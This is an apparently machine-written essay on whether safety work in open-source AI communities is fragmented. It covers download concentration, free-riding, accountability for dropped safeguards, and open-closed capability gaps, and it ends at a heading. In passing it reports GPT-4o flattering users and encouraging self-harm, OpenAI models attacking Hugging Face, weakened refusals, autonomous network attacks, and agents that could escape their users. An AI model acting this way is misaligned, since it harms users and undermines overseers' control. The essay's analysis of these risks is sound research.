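# Safety work in open-source AI communities: is it fragmented, and can distributed contributors sustain alignment research?

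## How open AI projects and safety work are organised

In open AI development, people who may have no common employer build and share artificial intelligence in public. Volunteers, universities, nonprofits, government institutes and companies publish models, datasets and software, which other people download, change and republish. Most model sharing happens through Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and gives each one a discussion page. The site had 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025, according to *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026).

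Nobody manages safety work across open AI projects as a whole, and people disagree about whether it can prosper that way. Some expect duplicated, short-lived efforts that no one is responsible for. Others expect many independent contributors to find more faults, and check the findings better, than a few company teams could. A third view is that such work lasts only where a small salaried group makes decisions and maintains the project while outsiders contribute. Comparing these views requires establishing what "open" covers, what safety work consists of, and who gets to do it.

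### Open weights and open source

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must release the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it.

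According to *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), Pythia, OLMo and T5 pass the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, while Meta's Llama 3 and xAI's Grok fail. Grok fails despite its permissive Apache 2.0 licence because xAI withholds the training data. BLOOM and Falcon fall in between. Their licences contain behavioural-use clauses, which forbid stated uses and are one of the most common ways to write ethics into a release. Any such clause takes a model outside the definition, however good the reason for it. Everyday usage is looser. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025), for example, uses "open source AI" as an umbrella term for software, models and datasets.

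Safety researchers can observe a model's behaviour and examine its internals with the weights alone, but they often also need the training data to find out why it behaves that way. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Ai2, the research institute that makes OLMo. Two outside researchers, Land and Bartolo, had studied "glitch tokens", fragments of text that make a model fail in strange but repeatable ways, and suspected that these fragments had appeared too rarely in the training data. This is much easier to check when the whole training corpus is public, and an Ai2 developer said the finding led to work that improved the institute's later models.

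Such checks are possible for a shrinking share of the models people use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### What counts as safety work

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Safety work includes alignment work as well as testing, safeguards, documentation and rules of use. People need different things to do each kind of work.

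| Kind of work | Example | Model internals? | Large compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Tracing which internal computations produce an answer | Yes | Seldom, on small models |
| Research on alignment training | Testing whether a training method makes a model more honest | Yes | Often |
| Evaluations | A repeatable test of whether a model gives dangerous instructions | No, its answers are enough | Only for very large models or test sets |
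| Safeguards | Training a model to refuse, or filtering its inputs and outputs | For training, yes; for filters, no | Sometimes |
| Documentation | A page stating a model's tests and known risks | No | No |
| Rules of use | A licence or a code of conduct | No | No |

Distributed contributors, who work on a shared project from different organisations or independently, usually have time and access to open-weight models but seldom have much compute. A company safety team, employed and managed by one AI developer, can normally also use that developer's hardware and unreleased models.

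Work that needs few resources can still be neglected, so the table should not be read as a forecast of what gets done. Documentation takes little besides time, yet *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, a 2024 study of Hugging Face, found that about 15.9% of the usable models there had documentation of evaluations and 2.2% had documentation of risks. A shortage of hardware does not explain why developers leave risks undocumented. Rules of use face a different limit, since anyone can draft a licence but only the party that releases a model can attach one to it.

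### Who decides and who can join

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects for a study revised in 2026. They started from 250 much-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face and sorted these by the kind of organisation behind each. The list had no community-driven projects, so the researchers added some they knew of, including Masakhane, a grassroots network for African languages. The final sample covers projects from Meta's Llama to work by the National Library of Norway. These are well-known successes, and projects that died early were unlikely to be included. The interviewees were also describing their own work.

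The interviews yielded five organisational models. In a company-led project such as Llama, one firm makes the training decisions, and outsiders become involved only afterwards, as users. A single research institute may also run a project this way. AI Singapore, hosted by the National University of Singapore, requires a contract for most outside contributions to its SEA-LION models. Several institutes may share a project under a common grant, as in OpenGPT-X, where ten German organisations each had a defined part of the work.

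The remaining two are grassroots models, in which volunteers do much of the work with the support of a central sponsor. In one, the sponsor is a nonprofit, as with EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online chat server. In the other, it is a company, as with the BigScience Workshop, where Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers. The two models can be hard to tell apart. Aya, a multilingual project with over 3,000 contributors, was organised by the nonprofit arm of a startup, and Linåker and colleagues classify it under one model in their results and the other in their discussion.

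All five have a central person or group in charge. Even at the SpeakLeash Foundation, a Polish nonprofit with about 100 active volunteers, the founders make the critical decisions about training its Bielik models. The volunteers build tools for collecting data, and the community has given more than 60,000 answers to surveys assessing toxic text. Those answers are a real contribution to safety, and people could give them without hardware or a say in the training run.

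Linåker and colleagues distinguish six areas of collaboration in open AI projects: models, data, software, evaluation, compute, and a "non-technical" or community area that includes documentation and user support. Models and compute are the hardest to enter because they require scarce expertise or machines. Data work is laborious and restricted by copyright and ownership. Software divides more easily into separate pieces, though few outsiders can work on training code. Evaluation and community work are the most accessible. Of the kinds of safety work described above, newcomers will therefore find it easiest to contribute tests and documentation, and hardest to help train a model to behave well.

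Contributors' access also depends on the stage of a model's development. Before release, developers pre-train a language model on huge amounts of text to give it general ability, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. During pre-training, developers collaborate with selected partners, and a SpeakLeash developer told the interviewers that having 300 people involved in training "would be very unoptimized". Linåker and colleagues found relatively little open collaboration of any kind during post-training. Developers rely on public benchmarks, publish some of their post-training data, and occasionally show an unfinished model to trusted partners, as Hugging Face did when it let startups try early versions of its SmolLM.

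After a model is released, anyone can test it. They can also train it further, merge it with other models or compress it, and publish the result, which is called a derivative model. For example, the Indonesian company GoTo turned SEA-LION into a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese.

Developers do much of the practical work of aligning a model's behaviour during post-training, which is the stage outsiders see least. Someone who finds a fault after release can report it or repair a copy of the model, but the repair reaches only people who download that copy.

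Linåker and colleagues also call it striking that, copyright and data licensing aside, responsible practice and safety were "largely absent" from their findings. This absence is easy to overinterpret, because the interview guide covered collaboration, motives and governance, so developers had to bring up safety unprompted.

### Where users gather, and for how long

Download and contributor figures from Hugging Face bear on who might look after a model once it is released. In *The AI Community Building the Future?*, Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) used data collected in October 2023 on 348,181 models. They found that about 1% of models receive 99% of downloads, a figure Linåker and colleagues cite. Some 71% of the models had no downloads, and 87% had a single contributor.

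Later counts also show downloads concentrated in a small share of models. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of each model per user per day, to limit the effect of automated traffic, and found that 2,875 of 1.88 million models, about 0.15%, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face attributes that half to only 200 models, apparently because it misread the sample, which took the top 200 for each of 265 weeks. For 2026, theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of nearly three million models accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

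A group that tested a few thousand open models would cover about half of what people download, so the task is smaller than the size of the catalogue suggests. A mistake in a popular model also does more harm because many other models build on it. Downloads only roughly measure use. Some software fetches old models automatically and does nothing with them, as Longpre and colleagues point out, while a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people. The dominant models may also come from many developers. In the same data, counting only models less than a year old, the share of downloads from developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half.

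Users gather round a new model and then move on. Choksi and colleagues examined 1.12 million models and found that only 8.5% had received any comment or pull request (a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject). Activity on a model lasted about six weeks on average, and tended to fall more steeply in larger groups. They call these communities nomadic, and give the example of users of MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, who gather round one release and then reappear at the next.

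Ordinary open-source software is readable text, so a person who finds a fault can propose a correction to the exact line. If a maintainer, who reviews changes and keeps the project working, accepts the correction, the next version contains it. Users stay because switching is difficult, and some of them become contributors, so a lasting community forms around one codebase. A trained model gives users and contributors much less reason to stay. It consists of billions of numbers, with no faulty line to correct, and a developer with limited compute would rather train a successor than keep revising the old model. Outside contributions therefore tend to be to the documentation. Choksi and colleagues write that for a software project to behave like this, its community would have to break away and start a rival copy every 50 days.

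It is less clear how far this applies to safety work. The measurements cover comments and pull requests on Hugging Face, but not conversations on Discord and Reddit, where some of the steadier groups meet. Many safety tools are also ordinary software, and a test suite can remain in use after all the models it was run on have been abandoned.

### Two senses of fragmentation

Fragmentation is the division of effort or rules among groups that do not coordinate, which leaves work duplicated, incompatible or undone. Fragmented effort is worth distinguishing from fragmented rules.

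Developers told Linåker and colleagues that effort is fragmented across competing frameworks for training and evaluating models. A Hugging Face developer wished for one training framework that everyone contributed to, but explained that some teams want production-ready software and others want something light enough to experiment with.

The rules for open models are fragmented, both in what they let people do and in who states them. Osborne and colleagues found that 65% of the models in their data had no licence. Two licences with behavioural-use clauses, OpenRAIL and CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, covered about a quarter of the rest, or roughly 8% of all models. Even when a model has terms, it can be hard to find out what they are. Choksi and colleagues quote a user of OrangeMix, a model for drawing anime, who had read on one site that commercial use was allowed and on several others that it was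 not.

Shared testing and shared licensing can each occur without the other. A community could agree on a single test suite and still publish under dozens of licences, or adopt one licence for models that nobody tests.

Repeated effort is not always wasted. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model but kept back the data and the training framework, Hugging Face's SmolLM team and a lab at Ant Group both set out to recreate its capabilities. The two projects overlapped, but each could supply the recipe that DeepSeek had withheld and serve as a check on the other. Counting the groups working on a problem is therefore not enough to tell whether the repetition is useful or harmful. Replication is useful when the second result can correct or extend the first, which requires people to publish their methods in a form others can compare. The harm comes when a team unknowingly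 rebuilds what exists, or produces results that nobody can compare with anyone else's, while other work goes undone.

The three positions are compatible with nearly all of this. They differ on how much of the current fragmentation is wasted effort and how much is checking, and on whether volunteers stay long enough to maintain what they start. They also differ on whether shared tools remain reliable once many people depend on them, and whether outsiders, who mostly start working with a model after its release, can match the work of company safety teams.

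## The case that open development splits safety work up

Some critics of open development work in it themselves. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, work at organisations such as AI Sweden and LAION, a nonprofit that publishes datasets and models for anyone to use. Their paper is mostly about who can afford to build and run capable models, but one short passage on safety contains the central claim of this case. They write that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, and that red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), alignment tuning and monitoring need sustained investment, which volunteer communities and underfunded organisations "cannot reliably provide".

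Volunteers can test a model once, but doing safety work reliably means repeating the tests and repairing what fails, because people keep finding new ways around a model's refusals after its release. The short-lived communities that Choksi and colleagues observed around open models are poorly suited to this.

Tan and colleagues offer no data or citation for the claim. Elsewhere in the paper, they even credit two open communities, EleutherAI and LAION, with evaluation software that has become a de facto industry standard. The case therefore depends on the arguments for it, some of which are good.

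### Choices fixed before release

A developer makes many of the decisions that matter for safety while selecting the training data and pre-training the model. Tan and colleagues point out that those decisions are already built in by the time the weights are public.

They cite nothing here either, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review research that supports them. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and removing it afterwards is hard. One team in their review filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. This adds little work for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but an outsider who wants the same result after release has to do the whole training run as well as the filtering.

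The evidence supports only part of this claim, though. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole field of technical knowledge, but according to Casper and colleagues it does not produce lasting safeguards for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. Outsiders can change much of that behaviour through further post-training on their own copy, so they are shut out mainly from decisions about what a model knows.

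### Scattered feedback and divided compute

When a company runs its own chatbot, the conversations pass through its servers, so it can see where the model fails. It can also collect users' ratings and train the next version on them, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Open models run on laptops, rented servers and company networks, and each operator sees only its own users' conversations. A fault that occurs across many operators may therefore look like an isolated error to each of them. Pooling what they learn is difficult because the copyright status of much data is unclear, and a lab that publishes a model may have no agreement to share data with the firms that host it.

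Tan and colleagues make this point about capability, since the closed model has more to learn from and pulls further ahead. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues describe the consequence for safety, which is that a developer who cannot observe a model in use cannot detect patterns of abuse. The framework is a joint document by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. It also lists local control of data as a benefit of open weights, which is the same fact from the user's side. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines to keep patient records in the building is unlikely to send its logs to a distant lab.

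Computing time can be split too finely as well. European teams used grants from EuroHPC, a European supercomputing programme, and from national centres to train models for particular languages, such as CroissantLLM for French and English and GPT-SW3 for the Nordic languages. The models worked for their languages, but Tan and colleagues write that the projects had divided the public compute so far that none had enough to reach the frontier. Contributors can write parts of a test suite separately and then combine them, but many small training runs do not add up to one large model.

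European projects have since begun to pool resources. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, has more than ten million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on four supercomputers. It had released only small reference models when Tan and colleagues wrote their paper, which describes the quality of Europe's public models as unremarkable compared with Qwen or DeepSeek.

None of this was safety work, and the division was not obviously a mistake. GPT-SW3 existed because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish, and one pooled project might have served Swedish speakers worse. The division matters for safety because some research, such as trying a data filter on a highly capable model, requires control of a large training run, and no public team has that when compute is divided. Dividing compute does much less harm to people who write tests or study the internals of small models.

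### Why a useful safeguard can go unpaid for

The economic reasoning behind the case is much older than AI. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its makers cannot easily stop anyone from using. A freely published safety test fits this definition. Since people can use the test whether or not they pay for it, each has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free-riding. Tan and colleagues note that a large open model fits the definition less well, because running one takes chips and energy that someone has to buy.

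In an invented example, a suite of safety tests costs $100 a year to maintain, and each of the fifty organisations that use it gains $10 a year. Together they gain $500, five times the cost. But none of them pays for it, because an organisation that covered the whole cost alone would lose $90 a year.

The users could split the cost. At 2 each, every user would come out 8 ahead, but any one of them could come out 10 ahead by not paying while the rest still did. If so many stopped paying that fewer than ten were left, each share would be more than 10, so even willing payers would lose by paying and the arrangement would collapse. Fifty organisations that knew one another might keep such an agreement going, but that seems less likely among fifty strangers who downloaded the same file.

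| Who pays the 100 | Payer's gain from the tests | Payer's result | Result for all, after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary user | 10 | −90 | +400 |
| All fifty, in equal shares | 10 each | +8 each | +400 |
| One user who gains 150 | 150 | +50 | +540 |
| An outside funder | 0 | −100 | +400 |

Now suppose that one of the fifty gains 150, perhaps because it runs the tests on every product it sells. It pays the 100 and still gains 50, while the other forty-nine use the tests for free. The tests survive, but that user's needs determine what they cover. Suppose adding more languages would cost another 60, and would be worth 30 to the large user and 4 to each of the others. The large user would refuse to pay for them, even though they would be worth 226 to the group as a whole.

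An outside funder that cares about the 500 can pay even if it gains nothing itself. The French government did something similar when it invested in the core developers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library with over 3.5 billion downloads (Smith, Patel and colleagues, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026). But the work needs funding every year, and users lose that support when a grant ends. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes a similar difficulty at llama.cpp, a program for running open models on one's own computer. The project's financial arrangements gave it time but did not fund full-time maintenance or release review indefinitely, and a buyer acquired ggml.ai, the company behind it. Tan and colleagues want public institutions to provide lasting funding.

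They also observe that the free riders include some of the richest firms in the field. Volunteers write evaluations, tools and datasets believing they are building something shared, but much of the value goes to companies whose own models are closed. Such a company could easily be the user in the example who gains 150, and nothing obliges it to disclose that gain while someone else pays for the work.

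Research on older open-source software gives some evidence that effort doesn't always go where it is needed. In *Underproduction*, Champion and Hill (2021) studied Debian, a free operating system whose contributors choose their own tasks. They ranked its packages by how widely people install them and by how quickly maintainers resolve their bugs. If effort followed need, the two rankings would match, but at least 4,327 packages were maintained less well than their importance warranted. In a market, rising demand raises the price and draws in producers, but volunteers get no such signal. The measure only compares packages with others of similar importance, so it doesn't show that any of them is dangerous, though neglect of this kind did precede the Heartbleed security flaw of 2014.

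Adding more volunteers may not solve the problem. *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (Champion and Hill, 2024) found that packages with more contributors had a higher risk of underproduction, and that those with a declared maintenance team did no better than the rest. Perhaps troubled packages attract helpers. In that case the helpers may be doing some good, but their number is a poor guide to whether a package is being maintained well.

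### Who answers for a safeguard

Even a well-funded safeguard needs someone with the duty and the power to keep it in place. System safety, an engineering discipline applied to aircraft and cars among other things, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisations around them. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies this to AI in general and concludes that no model can be safe in isolation. Whether an output does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next.

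Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, use the same approach to ask whether openness delivers what people want from it. They imagine an organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code, data and a permissive licence, so that local schools and developers can adapt it. The model is fully open by the usual checklists. But another party may own the training data and close later versions of it, and the local institutions may lack the money and staff to maintain the model without constant help from the organisation that made it. The community has then lost the independence it was supposed to gain, even though every component is still as open as it was at release. Paris and Rismani argue that systems can drift like this after a sound start, so someone has to keep monitoring and correcting them.

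Their reasoning also applies to safeguards that somebody drops, though they do not discuss that case. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and publish it with a filter. A software firm then trains the model further for customer service. A hobbyist compresses the firm's version to fit on a phone, and an app maker uses that copy but leaves out the filter because it slows the replies. Each step may be reasonable on its own. The software firm may not know that it has weakened the model's refusals, since further training on harmless, commonly used data can do this, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite. If the app then hurts someone, the original developer had no control over it, and the app maker may never have seen the original tests.

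According to Tse and colleagues, it is unsettled who is responsible when people modify an open model for harmful purposes after its release. Smith and colleagues also list accountability and liability among the unresolved questions from a workshop whose 75 registered participants came from universities, government, industry and civil society.

Developers face the same difficulty with repairs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that open-weight developers also cannot guarantee that users will adopt a corrected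 version.

Some participants in open development can be held legally responsible for safety. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes those who supply software commercially liable without proof of fault. On that reading, cloud providers, hosting platforms and companies that sell fine-tuning could all be liable for foreseeable harm from missing safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that under the EU's code of practice, anyone who significantly changes a model's capabilities becomes its "provider" and takes on a provider's duties. These rules reach businesses, but a volunteer who uploads a modified model for free, without greatly changing its capabilities, seems to fall outside both, and this dispute is largely about such people. Liability also gives a business a reason to maintain its own safeguards, but it does not put anyone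 in charge of the shared ones.

### Upkeep, discovery and the comparison with companies

Free-riding explains a shortage of maintenance better than a shortage of discovery. A person who finds a new flaw in a popular model can take credit for it and may get a job out of it. They would get little credit for spending the following year updating the test for that flaw each time the surrounding software changes. In the invented example, a researcher who gains 10 from the tests and values the reputation at 95 will bear the cost of 100 in the first year. Once the work is routine and the reputation is worth only 20, the same person stops. On this account, open communities should be good at finding flaws and worse at maintaining the tests for them.

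The difference is one of degree, however. Safety research also costs a lot up front and benefits people who did not pay for it, which is the usual argument for public research grants, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains. Casper and colleagues call work on safeguards for open models risky and poorly rewarded for researchers. Discoveries that are cheap to make and easy to publish may well be plentiful, but work that needs a large training run or ends in a dull negative result can go unfunded, just as maintenance does.

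Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation for thin safety work either. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded model families released in 2025, one from each organisation. Most of the developers were companies, including Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Four of the ten developers did not report selecting training data for safety, and none reported a staged release or a method for tracing copies. They may have taken steps they did not write down, and several of these companies publish separate filtering models. Still, Alibaba and Google are well-funded companies. Casper and colleagues say that private actors have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. That fits the public-good argument, since the firm would bear the cost and strangers would get much of the benefit, but it weakens the suggestion that volunteers are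 at fault.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that companies, too, have an incentive to free-ride on one another's safety spending. Rivals that keep their results private may also repeat one another's experiments or mistakes without knowing it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens because the work is unpublished, but they can see when open projects overlap. A comparison based on visible duplication will therefore make open work look more wasteful than it is.

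Some knowledge does pass between open and closed development. Proprietary developers frequently adopt techniques and safety practices that began with open models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and improvements in closed systems often inform open research. But open communities usually lack a manager who can tell two teams to stop doing the same job. A company has one, though that manager has no authority over teams at rival companies.

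## The case that many independent contributors serve alignment better

Supporters of open development see the lack of a common manager as an advantage, because nobody can send every team down the same wrong path. Their argument took a clear form in 2023, about eight months after Meta released the first Llama model. It has four premises:

1. Alignment will come mainly from practical experiments on real models, and much less from a breakthrough in theory.
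2. Those experiments require a model's weights.
3. Far more people who could do them work outside the leading AI companies than inside.
4. Projects inside the companies resemble one another, so outsiders will try a wider range of ideas.

If all four hold, a developer that withholds its weights shuts most potential alignment researchers out of the work.

### Tinkering, weights and head counts

In 2023 developers relied on methods worked out largely by experiment, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and activation steering. In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen set of numbers to a model's internal state as it runs and sees how the answers change. The emphasis on tinkering is a fair description of how the field had progressed up to then, but it is less reliable as a forecast. Repairs that work on today's models might fail on far more capable ones, and if nobody could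 safely experiment on those, theory would matter more.

If developers had stopped publishing the weights of large models in 2019, the last one available to outsiders might have been BERT, an early Google model for analysing text. Some interpretability research would still have gone ahead, because much of it used BERT and older image-recognition networks. But most later work on language models used GPT-2 and Llama, and outsiders could hardly have experimented with training a chatbot on human feedback. Companies would have lost less, because customers pay them for more capable models, and a firm can build most products by sending text to someone else's model and getting text back. Open releases also attract people who go on to make models more capable. Supporters accept this drawback but think it is smaller than the loss to alignment would be if the releases stopped.

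Many safety evaluations need only a model's answers, so the claim about weights is too strong for safety work as a whole. Partial access can also help. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that some standard measures of accuracy require the probabilities behind a model's answers, which closed services often hide. Weights also don't make up for missing training data. Of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with enough information about its training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

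In 2023 the estimate was at most about 50 interpretability and alignment researchers at each of the largest companies, and a few hundred altogether, against a far larger number of academics, doctoral students and hobbyists. These figures were guesses and are now out of date. They also compare people paid to do alignment work with people who were only potential contributors. Most of Hugging Face's 13 million users, for example, presumably came for something other than alignment. Supporters also grant that company researchers contribute more per person.

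The size of the best open models is a bigger obstacle for hobbyists now than it was in 2023. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the overall leader on a widely used index. Hobbyists can still do useful work on older capabilities. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

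### What independence is worth

Company researchers tend to work in large teams on a shared plan, and the companies follow one another's work closely. If the plan is wrong, many people make the same mistake. Doctoral students and hobbyists choose their own topics, so their mistakes should overlap less.

Suppose twenty projects each have a 5% chance of solving some alignment problem. If they are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Now suppose the same projects fall into four groups of five, and the projects in each group succeed or fail together because they rely on the same idea. There are then only four independent attempts, and the chance of at least one success drops to about 19%. An average of one project succeeds in either case, but in the grouped case successes come five at a time,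 and four of the five add nothing.

This favours outsiders only if each has a reasonable chance of success. With less compute and experience, each might have a 0.5% chance. Twenty independent projects would then have less than a 10% chance of producing at least one success, which is lower than the chance for the four company groups. It would take 41 independent projects to match the company groups.

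| Illustrative case | Chance that a project succeeds | Chance of at least one useful success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent projects | 5% | 64% |
| 20 projects in four groups that succeed or fail together | 5% | 19% |
| 20 independent outsiders | 0.5% | just under 10% |
| 41 independent outsiders | 0.5% | 19% |
| 20 independent projects, with one success in five noticed | 5% | 18% |

The last row is about recognition. A solution that nobody notices is useless, so if people overlook four out of five successes, the benefit of independence disappears. Successes also get harder to notice as projects multiply. Among 200 outsiders who each have a 0.5% chance of succeeding, we should expect one real success. If 5% of the others mistakenly announce one, there will also be about ten false successes, and someone has to test them all.

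Outsiders are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Most work with the same few popular models, and often the same data. BAAI, a Chinese research institute, told Linåker and colleagues that other developers had used its post-training dataset on more than 130 models within three months of its release. Some open models may even inherit behaviors from closed ones. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Moonshot had trained its model partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude.

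There is also a little evidence that open models behave alike. In a test of decisions about cancer care, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that four of five open-weight models gave closely matching verdicts, with agreement of about 80% between some pairs. Two of the four were successive versions from one company, and a medical test is weak evidence about alignment research. Still, testing a finding on three open models may provide fewer than three independent checks.

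The calculation also fits poorly with the first premise, because it assumes one success is enough, whereas a field that advances by tinkering needs many small improvements. That makes variety more valuable. On the same invented numbers, twenty independent projects would produce one distinct idea on average, and the four groups only 0.2. But someone then has to combine the ideas in a working model, and supporters of the argument concede that companies can exploit a good idea much faster than anyone else.

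### How far open models trail

The 2023 argument depends mainly on open models continuing to trail the leading companies' models by a significant margin. While they do, an open release mostly has abilities that a company has already explored. If an open model were at the frontier, people could discover new dangerous abilities in it after thousands had already downloaded it. Even a trailing model could become a problem if its many users improved it faster than the companies improved theirs. The argument would also fail if someone openly released software for capable agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet on their own.

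Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open model's score on a general index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

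Other measurements vary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which is the closest of these in time to the original argument. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, based its figure on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

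| Date | What the testers compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Several kinds of task | 5 to 22 months | *Beyond the Binary* |
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
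| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months | Raschka |

Open models still trail, so the condition holds in that sense. It is harder to say whether the margin is *significant*. The general indexes may understate the gap. Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, and guessed six, because it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

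On the other hand, an open model can now overtake a leading company's model without leading the field. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another general index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), which was published before the weights were out. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working software attacks before publishing the weights, so the company seems to have thought it capable enough to need precautions.

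A company has roughly three to seven months to discover a danger in its own model and warn others before anyone can download a comparable one. This gap is the main safety condition in the research argument for open weights, and it is much less reassuring than a gap of a year or more. However, a smaller gap also strengthens the research argument, because what alignment researchers learn from an open model is more likely to apply to the latest closed ones.

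The condition about escaping agents is harder to check. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK and US government institutes found Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. It was well behind the leading American models. The tests did not cover whether an agent could leave its user and keep itself running, which would require more than such attacks.

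### Who decides what counts as safe

Someone has to decide which outputs are harmful, and a few companies in a few countries may decide badly for everyone else. That would be another reason to have many contributors even if company teams were better at research.

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 people to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. They came from companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind as well as from universities, nonprofits and government. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, they grappled with the premise that no model is universally safe or aligned, and said that companies often define harm narrowly before launching a product. In the proceedings, François and colleagues conclude that openness can improve safety by letting outsiders inspect systems and people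 fix problems where they occur, and by involving more cultures in oversight. They also list gaps and duplicated tools.

These judgements come from an invited group, and the hosts had already argued for openness, calling it "an antidote not a poison" in their 2023 open letter. The judgement about culture still seems plausible, because someone who doesn't speak a language is poorly placed to tell a threat from a joke in it.

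Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) argues that when only a few organisations write safety rules, their blind spots affect everyone, and users can neither see nor fix them. It discusses OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that judges whether text breaks a safety policy written by the developer using it. Hugging Face welcomed the model's release but pointed out that OpenAI had kept its own policies and examples private. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a stake in the matter.

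The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the greatest danger from AI is that it will concentrate power. In *Plural AI* (2026), he compares AI to the printing press and calls for many competing models, with developers using them to check one another's AIs. He also argues that defenders need broad access to secure their own systems. An incident in July 2026, described in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), supports his point about access. When OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, commercial models refused to analyse material from the attack, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines.

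Access does not guarantee protection, though. A software fix helps only after people have tested and installed it, and attackers can exploit the flaw before then. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open model had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Naam himself expects intrusions to get worse in the near term.

His argument also supports open weights less strongly than it supports competition. He says several rival companies with closed models are already much safer than a single company, and that open weights add to this safety. He would reconsider if he believed a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. The 2023 argument had a similar limit, since it assumed that the models of the time could do harm but could not threaten humanity's survival.

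### What Polish volunteers knew

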